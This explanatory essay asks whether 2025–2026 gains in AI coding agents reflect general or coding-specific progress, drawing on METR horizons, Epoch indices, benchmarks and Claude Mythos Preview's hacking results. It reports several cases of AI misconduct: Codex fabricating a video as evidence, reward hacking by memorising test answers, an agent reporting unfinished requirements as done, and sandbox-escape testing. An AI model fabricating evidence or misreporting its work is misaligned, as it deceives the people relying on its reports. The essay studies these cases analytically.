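# Do the 2025–2026 gains in AI coding agents show general progress or progress in one domain?

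## The question and the terms it needs

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software. Its core is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model works in a loop, using tools to read files, write and run code, see the results and try again. From late 2025, coding agents began to finish long programming tasks with little supervision, and in 2026 their successors became much better at finding and exploiting security flaws. Some researchers take these gains as a sign that AI is improving at nearly everything, while others see them as progress in programming and similar tasks.

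Both sides can point to examples. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, remarked that the company's top paid coding agent could work for an hour and coherently restructure an entire code base, while its free voice assistant fumbled very simple questions. Willison (2026), a programmer who quoted the remark on his weblog, gave part of the explanation: the voice assistant ran on a much older and weaker model. But the best models have odd gaps too, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, relays the example of someone who asks whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, when the right answer is to drive because the car has to be there. And late in 2026 One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* still described AI as quite a bad long-form writer, though its mathematics had gone from terrible to superhuman.

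### The model and its harness

A language model on its own only produces text. The software that gives it tools, memory and instructions is the harness. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses this term for the company's own agent, Codex. The model and harness together form an agent. Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, defines agents as systems that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

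ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* illustrates the loop with a request to fix a bug in a login module. The model first requests several files, which the harness fetches. It then requests the existing tests, and the harness runs them and returns the failures. The model writes a change, and the harness applies it and reruns the tests. A style checker flags a problem, the model corrects it, and the harness runs the tests once more before the agent returns the finished change. Some user requests take dozens of rounds. In each round, the model chooses the next step, and the harness carries it out, collects the output and controls what the agent may access or change.

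An agent's model and harness can each improve without the other. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* explains that a model is a single data file of trillions of numbers (its "weights"), and that even a minor new version is a big project. A harness is ordinary software, which programmers can adjust a little at a time. If an agent finishes longer tasks because its harness now keeps better notes, the model may be no better than before at programming or anything else.

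### Time horizons and capability indices

Two measurements dominate the debate. The first is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks in a set of more than a hundred, and take an average of the successful times (the geometric mean) as each task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the task's length. The curve has the form

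P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter: if β were 1, it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. The agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project, and someone who already knows the code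 would often be quicker.

The measurement also becomes less reliable as models improve. Once a model solves nearly all the hardest tasks in the set, the results no longer show its upper limit. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) has reached saturation when top models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) noted that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR now marks any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

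The other measurement, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gets round saturation by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates it from 41 of them. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares the method to chess ratings: each model has one number for capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which reflects how quickly it saturates. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

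1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A statistical fit finds the values of C, D and s that best match all the known scores. This puts two models on the same scale even if they were never scored on the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they were scored on. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. When the index was released, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

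Epoch also publishes domain-specific ECIs, each of which uses only benchmarks from one field, such as software, mathematics or cyber. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch scales all these indices to the general one, so equal scores in mathematics and software do not mean equal skill in the two fields. Like the benchmarks they use, all the indices are vulnerable to developers tuning a model to do well on particular tests.

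Forecasters care how far the gains in coding reach because many of their forecasts start from measurements of coding. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Yet the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called the set "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", a use that Witkin, who quotes the remark in *Against the METR graph*, argues against. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* extrapolates directly from the growth of software horizons to a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying METR's chart. Extrapolating from software to work in general is sound only if other abilities improve along with coding or soon after it. METR does not assume this, and expects horizons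 to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Even for real tasks inside AI companies, Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models reach 80% success at about nine minutes of human work at Google and about 16 at OpenAI (after his own upward adjustment), whereas extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times longer.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

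Much of the recent improvement in coding came from one training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 applying this method to code.

For example, a function might be meant to merge overlapping calendar bookings but mishandle bookings that only touch. The developers have ten unit tests for it, which are small programs that each run one piece of code on a known input and compare the output with the right answer. Given 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00, the function should return 9:00–11:00. In a common version of the method, training on this task goes as follows.

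1. The training system sets up a fresh copy of the faulty code in an isolated environment and instructs the model to repair it.
2. The model makes, say, sixteen separate attempts. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. One corrects the comparison of end times, another edits the wrong file.
3. After each attempt a program runs the ten tests. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 if any fails. Suppose that four attempts pass.
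4. The system subtracts the average reward, 4/16 or 0.25, from each result. A successful attempt now counts +0.75 and a failed one −0.25.
5. The system changes the model's weights a little, so that the choices made in the successful attempts become more probable and those in the failed attempts less so. Then it moves on to the next task.

The weights move in the direction of Σ (r_i − r̄) ∇ log p(y_i), where r_i is the reward for attempt y_i, r̄ is the average reward, and p(y_i) is the probability the model assigns to that attempt.

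No one shows the model a correct repair. The reward applies to the whole attempt, so training reinforces useful steps, such as reproducing the bug before changing the code, along with the repair itself. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that models trained this way develop strategies that look to people like reasoning, such as splitting a problem into intermediate steps and going back when something fails. However, the model learns nothing if all sixteen attempts fail or all succeed, because every number in step 4 is then zero, so developers need tasks near the edge of its ability. The reward also depends only on the tests, so a repair that no colleague could read earns the full reward if it passes, as does a cheat that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the stored answers.

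The method needs certain conditions, which programming meets. Karpathy names three (quoted in Willison, 2025): one can start a new attempt from scratch, one can make a great many attempts, and an automatic process can reward each of them. A checkable task is one whose result a program can quickly judge right or wrong, such as repairing the booking function or solving a mathematics problem with a numerical answer. A judgement task is one where only expert assessment or later events can show how good the result is, such as devising a business strategy or choosing a research question. Many real jobs include both kinds of task.

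### From better coding to better performance elsewhere

Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another kind. Someone debugging a program guesses the cause, thinks of a check that would expose a wrong guess, and keeps track of what the checks have ruled out. A doctor faced with puzzling symptoms does much the same. If training on code strengthens these habits in a form that does not depend on code, the model will also get better at medical diagnosis. This is transfer in the strict sense, because the model uses the same skill in both tasks.

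Agents can also use code as a tool for other work. An agent did the research, charts and page layouts for *30 Months on the Exponential* in minutes, working from a couple of sentences of suggestions from the author. An agent that gathers figures and plots them by writing programs can get better at making charts just by getting better at programming. An experimenter could distinguish this from reuse of a skill by taking away the model's ability to run code, which would remove only the gains that came through the tool.

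Coding agents may also speed up AI development itself, by writing the software that developers use to build and test the next model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's review of internal data at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain. These gains appear in later models, in whatever fields the developers choose to pursue. They could improve a model's medical advice even if nothing it learned from code helped with medicine. So a broad improvement in 2026 would not by itself establish transfer from coding to other fields.

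### Four readings of the gains

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, each of which has to be improved separately. These abilities rise together only because customers want all of them and developers do all the work. AI has at times resembled each world. AlphaGo fits the contingent one, since it was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models fit the deep one, since they were trained only to predict text but overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the post leans slightly towards the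 contingent one because of a small secondary pattern in the scores.

The general reading of the coding gains is that they reflect the deep world, where one underlying ability rose and improved performance on nearly everything. The separate-training reading is that they reflect the contingent world, where many skills rose together because developers paid to train each one.

On the checkable-task reading, ability rose across fields, but mainly where a program can check the results. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* describes such a divide, with code and mathematics on one side and "fuzzy" work like writing and consulting on the other. Karpathy's explanation fits two readings, since he credits both verifiable rewards and the high business value of code, which gives developers a reason to pay for that skill in particular. The software-only reading is the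 narrowest and limits the jump to programming and work very close to it.

All four allow for slow progress everywhere. They differ on where progress should have quickened along with coding.

| Field | General | Checkable-task | Separate-training | Software-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Faster gains, even without special training | Faster gains, since a program can confirm a break-in | Faster gains where developers paid for cyber training | Faster gains where the work consists of reading and writing code |
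| Mathematics | Faster gains | Faster gains, most of all on problems with checkable answers | Faster gains at developers that invest in mathematics | No change of pace |
| Judgement tasks | Faster gains | Gains lag well behind coding | Gains only where developers pay for expert grading | No change of pace |
| Unfamiliar games | Faster gains, even on first meeting a game | Faster gains, since a game has a score | Little gain until developers train on such games | No change of pace |
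| Office work | Faster gains throughout | Faster gains in reconciling accounts, slow ones in advice and memos | Gains one occupation at a time, following the spending | Gains only in scripts and similar work |

The mathematics row does little to separate the checkable-task reading from the separate-training one, because mathematics is easy to check and developers also invest in it. Unfamiliar games separate the two better, because a program can score the result but, in principle, no one has paid for the training. Office work is also useful because it reverses those conditions. Developers have strong commercial reasons to pay for training on it, but much of it is hard to check automatically. The readings can also be partly true, and more than one can apply at once. Which of them is right affects how long broad progress is likely to last. In a contingent world, as Epoch AI points out, developers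 must pay for every further point on every benchmark, and broad progress continues only as long as they keep investing.

A natural test of general progress is a task so odd that no developer would have trained for it, but outsiders do not know what went into the training. Willison has long asked new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle because he thought no developer would bother to train for it. In February 2026 Google's Jeff Dean posted an animated pelican on a bicycle, along with a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe in a tiny car, and Willison began to wonder whether developers had noticed his test. At a reader's suggestion, he later tried an opossum on an e-scooter. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, drew it very well, far better than the other models he tried. That result could reflect general ability or training on many animals and vehicles.

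## Coding agents from late 2025: what changed and how much

Programmers who use coding agents date the change to a few weeks in late 2025. In February 2026 Karpathy wrote, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He added that there were "a number of asterisks", but thought the new models could get through large tasks because they wrote better code, stayed coherent for longer and were more tenacious. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates the change slightly earlier, to Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and stresses the model's combination with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. He quotes another programmer, Adam Tornhill, who had written code by hand for almost four decades and wrote his last lines in late 2025 without realising they would be the last. Tornhill still ships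 software, but agents write it under his direction.

These reports come from people who liked the tools and learned to use them well. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, is equally enthusiastic but also describes failures. In 2025 he asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and produced a video showing the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu repeated the steps by hand and found that Codex had fabricated the video by recording it in an artificial browser environment that forced the failure. Codex's next answer was correct, and Luu judged that it had still saved him a great deal of time.

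One large project gives an idea of what agents can do at their best. In 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, gave a group of agents the 835-page manual for SQLite, a database program, and told them to write an equivalent in the programming language Rust. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, some agents only divided the work into smaller tasks, and others only wrote code. None had internet access or could see SQLite's own code or the tests, which run millions of database queries and compare the results with known answers. Every configuration Cursor tried passed all the tests.

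People contributed a good deal to this result. Cursor's staff designed the division of labour, built a version-control system that could record 1,000 changes a second, and set rules for agents whose edits clashed. The company's previous harness got stuck in conflicts between its agents' edits on the same task. The task also suited agents unusually well, because the manual specifies how the program should behave and every test query has a known answer.

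### A jump or a steady trend

Fowler repeats Willison's explanation that a small improvement in models can cross an "invisible capability line", suddenly making much harder coding problems solvable. On that account, the models became much more useful in December without a large jump in ability. METR's software time horizons are a natural way to check this. The table gives the 50% horizons, with confidence intervals in brackets.

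| Model | Added to METR's chart | Original task set | Larger task set of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 h (5 h to 66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | – | at least 16 h |

The larger-set values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). They predate METR's 3 March 2026 correction of a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the curve-fitting that limits extreme estimates. The correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. The last row is at the 16-hour limit of what METR can measure reliably, so it shows only that the tasks were too easy to measure that model's horizon accurately.

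On the original task set, the time horizon roughly doubled between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. On the larger set, it grew by only half, and the bigger increase came later, with Opus 4.6. The confidence intervals are too wide to tell which pattern is right. In an essay on METR's website, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors says they have no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

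The author has more confidence in the growth rate across many models. Over the long run, time horizons doubled every six to seven months, but in the nine months after METR published the paper in March 2025 they grew about sixfold, or one doubling every three and a half months. They grew by a factor of about 2.8 from March to August and about 2.1 between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so the faster growth began well before December. The ECI also rose steadily through these months.

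In September 2025, Interconnects' *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress* described the improvement in coding as slow and gradual, and predicted that agents would build complex production software in about 2027. It also cited OpenAI's report that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 tuned for coding agents, had worked unsupervised for more than seven hours on large tasks. Such long runs were possible before the winter, at least in OpenAI's own tests.

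METR finds very similar trends at 80% success, but these add little independent evidence because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. On that curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Suppose a model has an h of four hours and a β of 1, which makes its 80% horizon 60 minutes. Its successor does equally well on short tasks and solves a few more of the very long ones. The fitted curve flattens, and might now have an h of five hours and a β of 0.8. The 80% horizon would then drop to 53 minutes, although the new model is no worse at any task length.

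The tasks limit what the series can show. The original set had only about 170 tasks, and too few of them take a person more than two hours. Human times for most of the longer tasks are estimated, not measured, so a systematic error in the estimates would distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. All the tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. According to the essay, any such task can also be used for training, so METR would have to build more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do to avoid overstating real-world performance.

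A steady trend can still feel like a jump to someone deciding whether to hand over a job to an agent. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the agent completes the task with probability p^50.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Number of steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 34 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
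| 99.5% | 78% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

The difference between 98% and 99.5% is hardly noticeable in single steps, but it raises the share of tasks the agent completes from just over one in three to almost four in five. If a failed attempt takes an hour to read and repair, that improvement may turn the agent from a waste of time into a tool worth using every day. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that the agent completes half the time. Going from 98% to 99.5% halves the error rate twice, so at the 2025 pace of one doubling every three and a half months, it would take seven months without any sudden change in the rate of progress.

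Real agents can notice and undo mistakes, and they tend to fail on the same tasks repeatedly. Snowflake's *A Data Engineering Benchmark for AI Agents* tested agents three times on each of 103 tasks that involved building and repairing data pipelines. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 73.8% of first attempts and passed 64.1% of the tasks on all three runs. If every attempt had the same 73.8% chance of success, it would have passed only about 40% of the tasks all three times. Most of its failures therefore came from tasks that it could rarely or never do, and better models must also be completing steps that earlier models could not.

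Even so, the measurements fit a fast, steady trend that passed the point where agents became useful. They don't rule out a modest jump in late 2025, which would fit easily within the uncertainty intervals.

### The model and the harness

Fowler credits Opus 4.5 and Claude Code together, which leaves open how much each contributed. In comparisons that change one and keep the other fixed, the model has mostly made the bigger difference. *WideSWE* (2026) tests agents on changes that span several code repositories. With the same GPT model, Codex passed 81.7% of the tests for the requested changes and Claude Code passed 76.4%. With Claude Code running every model, scores ranged from 8.7% for a Gemini model to 76.4% for the GPT model. The gap between Codex and Claude Code was wider for bug fixes alone, where the GPT model scored 75% in Codex and 63% in Claude Code.

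Snowflake's results show a similar pattern. In the company's own harness, success on the first attempt ranged from 56.6% with Claude Sonnet 5 to 73.8% with Opus 5. Moving to Claude Code lowered Opus 5's rate by about four percentage points and made no difference to Sonnet 5's. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* used 65 changes that the company's engineers had already made to its software, and Opus 5 had about the same pass rate in all four harnesses. Snowflake sells a harness and would benefit from finding that harnesses have a large effect, so its finding of a small one is more believable. Costs differed more, and on the data tasks Claude Code with Opus 5 cost 3.9 times as much as Snowflake's harness.

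The harness seems to have mattered more in 2025. Interconnects tested Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot and found wide gaps, with Copilot far behind. It also reported a large and immediate improvement after updating an old copy of the Codex software. Perhaps the developers of the leading harnesses have since copied each other's best features. A very large project can still expose a weak harness, as Cursor's first attempt at SQLite did.

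*Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?* (Lynch, October 2026), a programmer's complaint, argues that the models do "the heavy lifting" while the harness holds them back. One agent divided a new feature into ten subtasks and did them one at a time, although several could have run in parallel. Another stopped two minutes into an overnight job to ask what to name a code branch, and waited until morning for the answer. Lynch blames the harness for both problems, but a model better at recognizing which questions can wait would not have stopped.

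The effects of the model and the harness are also hard to separate because developers train models for their own harnesses. GPT-5-Codex scored only slightly higher than GPT-5 on benchmarks, according to Interconnects, and differed mainly in how it behaved in coding tasks, such as spending less time on easy requests. To measure how much each contributed to the late 2025 gains, someone would have to run Opus 4.5 in the summer 2025 version of Claude Code and an older model in the December version.

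### Changed habits and output in one company

Fowler notes that the Christmas break also gave people who were normally too busy a couple of weeks to try the new models. Some of the apparent jump in December may have come from people seriously using these tools for the first time, after the tools had been improving all year.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

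To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, relative to coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The gain was small at first and grew with use. But developers decided when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and productive people may simply use them more. Two other statistical methods gave smaller estimates of the effect of starting to use AI, and neither was significant at the 5% level.

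The share of the company's pull requests labelled as AI-written rose to about 90%, most steeply after the release of Opus 4.5. That fits Karpathy's account, but the company was also rolling out Claude Code, and people were using it more every month. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of each model release on output. As a check, they added a fictitious release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The company's figures therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from better models and how much from practice.

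More pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software, but the developers did not reach the pull-request goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The researchers consider the company a favourable case because it put no limits on AI use and encouraged experiments.

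With more code to review, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Fewer of the human reviews included a written comment. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would not capture code that only becomes harder to maintain.

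METR's 2025 trial found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI, but it tested tools from early 2025, before the change. A later study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, cited by He and colleagues, found that they produced about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. AI may not have caused that increase, since engineers also have more reason to use it in weeks when they have a lot of coding to do.

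### Passing tests and finishing the job

For years the usual measure of coding agents was SWE-bench Verified. It gives an agent a real issue from an open-source Python project and runs the project's tests on its solution, though tests check only part of what a project needs. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents can replace human reviewers, cites best scores of over 50% in late 2024 and over 70% in late 2025.

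METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to judge 296 solutions without knowing which came from AI. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that they would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. They also approved only 68% of the human solutions that the projects had adopted, so METR scaled all the results to that rate. After scaling, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. The maintainers rejected some solutions for poor style and others because the code did not fix the problem.

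The maintainers' scores also improved more slowly than the test scores, by about 9.6 percentage points a year, though the evidence for this is statistically weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when measured by the tests, but only about eight minutes when measured by the maintainers' decisions. All five models in the study predate Opus 4.5, so the gap may have narrowed since.

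Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models' training data included some of the benchmark's problems, which inflates their scores. A difference of a few points near the top of this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a difference in ability.

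The gains were still large on a harder benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) collects problems that can take a professional hours or days. When the benchmark launched in September 2025, the best model, GPT-5, solved 23.3% of them. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) takes 26 of its 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of autumn 2026, passed 80.8% of those 26. To pass, it had to satisfy a simulated user as well as complete the task. The tasks and harness differ from those used at the launch, so the two figures give only a rough idea of the rise.

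The same agents did much worse on other parts of *PersonaCodeBench*. The best score on its tasks from Terminal-Bench 3 was 17.4%, or four out of 23. Harder tasks could explain that, but the models' ranking also changed from one set to another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 65.4% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks but none from DeepSWE, another benchmark of long programming tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol passed 57.1%. If a single ability governed all programming, a model that did well on one set should not do so badly on another. Most of the sets have only 19 to 28 tasks, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

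The models behind the December reports also had obvious gaps. In February 2026, the month of Karpathy's post, *SWE-Bench Mobile* reported results for 22 combinations of model and harness on 50 mobile app development tasks, with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 among the models. The best combinations each completed six tasks, or 12%.

The hardest test of the claim that coding agents "basically work" is SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from November 2026 that places an agent in a simulated software company. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 assignments, each in a different real code repository. Each assignment starts with a brief handover note. The agent has to find out the rest from 26 simulated colleagues and from company records, some of which conflict, and then write, test and hand over the software. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of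 the assignments. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed eight assignments, Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven, and none of the other nine models completed more than one.

An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes, so the share of assignments completed should be much lower than the share of tests passed. If an assignment had five independent requirements and the agent had a 63% chance of meeting each, it would meet all five about 10% of the time. When the researchers gave Astra the full requirements at the start, its share of passed tests rose to nearly 79%. Under the same assumptions, it would have completed about 31% of the assignments, but it still completed eight, because the failures were spread across nearly every assignment.

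According to records of its work, Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague told it to wait, it never followed up. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% involved one that the agent knew about but had not implemented correctly. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests, so a manager could not have relied on its handover notes.

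SWE-CoWork is a hard test. The reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines on average, across 60 files, and the agent has eight hours. A language model plays the colleagues, and real ones might be more or less helpful. But other recent tests show the same gap between partial and complete work. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on SWE-CoWork, also gives figures from the payments company Stripe. Agents that connected software to Stripe's payment system scored 78.1% on average, but only 29.4% of the runs passed every required check.

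In *Take It From Here*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had agents take over existing projects and gave them the full history of earlier requests. On average, the agents fully completed 4.95% of the requested changes, and 8.11% when told exactly what the result should be. With that extra information, 96.4% of their versions still built and 91% broke nothing that had worked before, but only 9% passed the tests for the requested change.

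*sudo L7* (2026) sets tasks at the level of a senior ("staff") engineer and also grades conduct that tests cannot check, such as whether the agent warned of a risk or overstated what it had done. The strongest agents passed about half their attempts. Agents' success on well-specified, tested tasks, together with the maintainers' lower scores, moderately supports the checkable-task reading. The support is not stronger because agents rarely finished SWE-CoWork's tasks, which are also graded by automatic tests. All this work is software, so none of it counts against the software-only reading.

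Code that passes today's tests may also be hard to extend. TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality*, by the head of a software company, summarises SlopCodeBench. In this benchmark, agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the specification changes. No agent solved any of the 20 problems from start to finish. In 80% of the runs, the program's complexity became increasingly concentrated in functions that were already too complex. The same measures stayed roughly level over time in 20 projects maintained by people.

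## Claude Mythos Preview: hacking skill attributed to better coding

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and gave access only to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at breaking into software. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) states that the company did not explicitly train the model to do this, and describes the skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

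To break into a program, an attacker must find a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone misuse the program. The attacker must then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something the program should prevent, such as running the attacker's own software.

Carlini and colleagues first asked Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, to exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Both models worked on a test copy that lacked some of the browser's protections. In another test, each model got one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash it caused on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 got no higher than level three, which it reached once. Mythos Preview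 reached level five, complete control of the program, on ten targets.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, nearly every successful Firefox run relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 exploits were less varied than they might seem. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models after the testers removed those two flaws.

### The argument behind the claim

Anthropic's explanation rests on four premises.

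1. Mythos Preview is much better at hacking than Opus 4.6.
2. Anthropic did not train it to hack.
3. Its training made it better at coding, reasoning and working unsupervised.
4. These improvements caused the better hacking, rather than some other difference between the two models.

If all four premises are true, the gain in hacking came from transfer. Test results can establish premise 1, but premises 2 and 4 depend on how Anthropic trained the model. The company describes its training data only as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

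The gain counts as transfer only if Anthropic's reinforcement learning did not reward the model for finding, reproducing or exploiting security flaws, even in a small share of its coding tasks. Tasks that reward a model for repairing such flaws are a borderline case, because a good repair requires working out how the flaw could cause harm, which is also a large part of writing an exploit. Anthropic could have used many repair tasks and still believed that it had not "explicitly" trained the model to attack software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news article, states that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

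Mythos Preview's training data certainly included text about hacking. When Carlini and colleagues asked the model to exploit known flaws in Linux, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. Its hacking skill could still have come from better coding, because a model could learn the facts from text and learn to apply them through training on coding. But if Mythos Preview was trained on much more security text than Opus 4.6 was, the extra text might explain the gain. The model also found flaws that nobody had known about, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. It cannot have memorised those flaws, but it could have been trained to find similar ones.

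Anthropic could test premise 4 by training two copies of the model, identically except that one skips the additional coding practice, and comparing how well they hack. Carlini and colleagues report no such experiment, so the premise rests on the company's judgement.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, provides independent evidence for premise 1. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes AISI's tests on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. An attack on the network takes 32 steps, from a first look around to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

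The rise from 16 steps to 22 is less dramatic than the rise from zero completed attacks to three. As with long programming tasks, a moderate gain in reliability at each step can take a model from never finishing to sometimes finishing.

Mythos Preview failed to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model, tested in May, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance.

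GPT-5.5's result makes it less likely that the jump came from something specific to Anthropic's training. The result is consistent with a broad advance in AI, but also with two companies adding security tasks to their training at about the same time.

Both networks were easier targets than many real ones. The model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders and was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Anthropic's system card summarises other external testing, in which an early version found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain a program).

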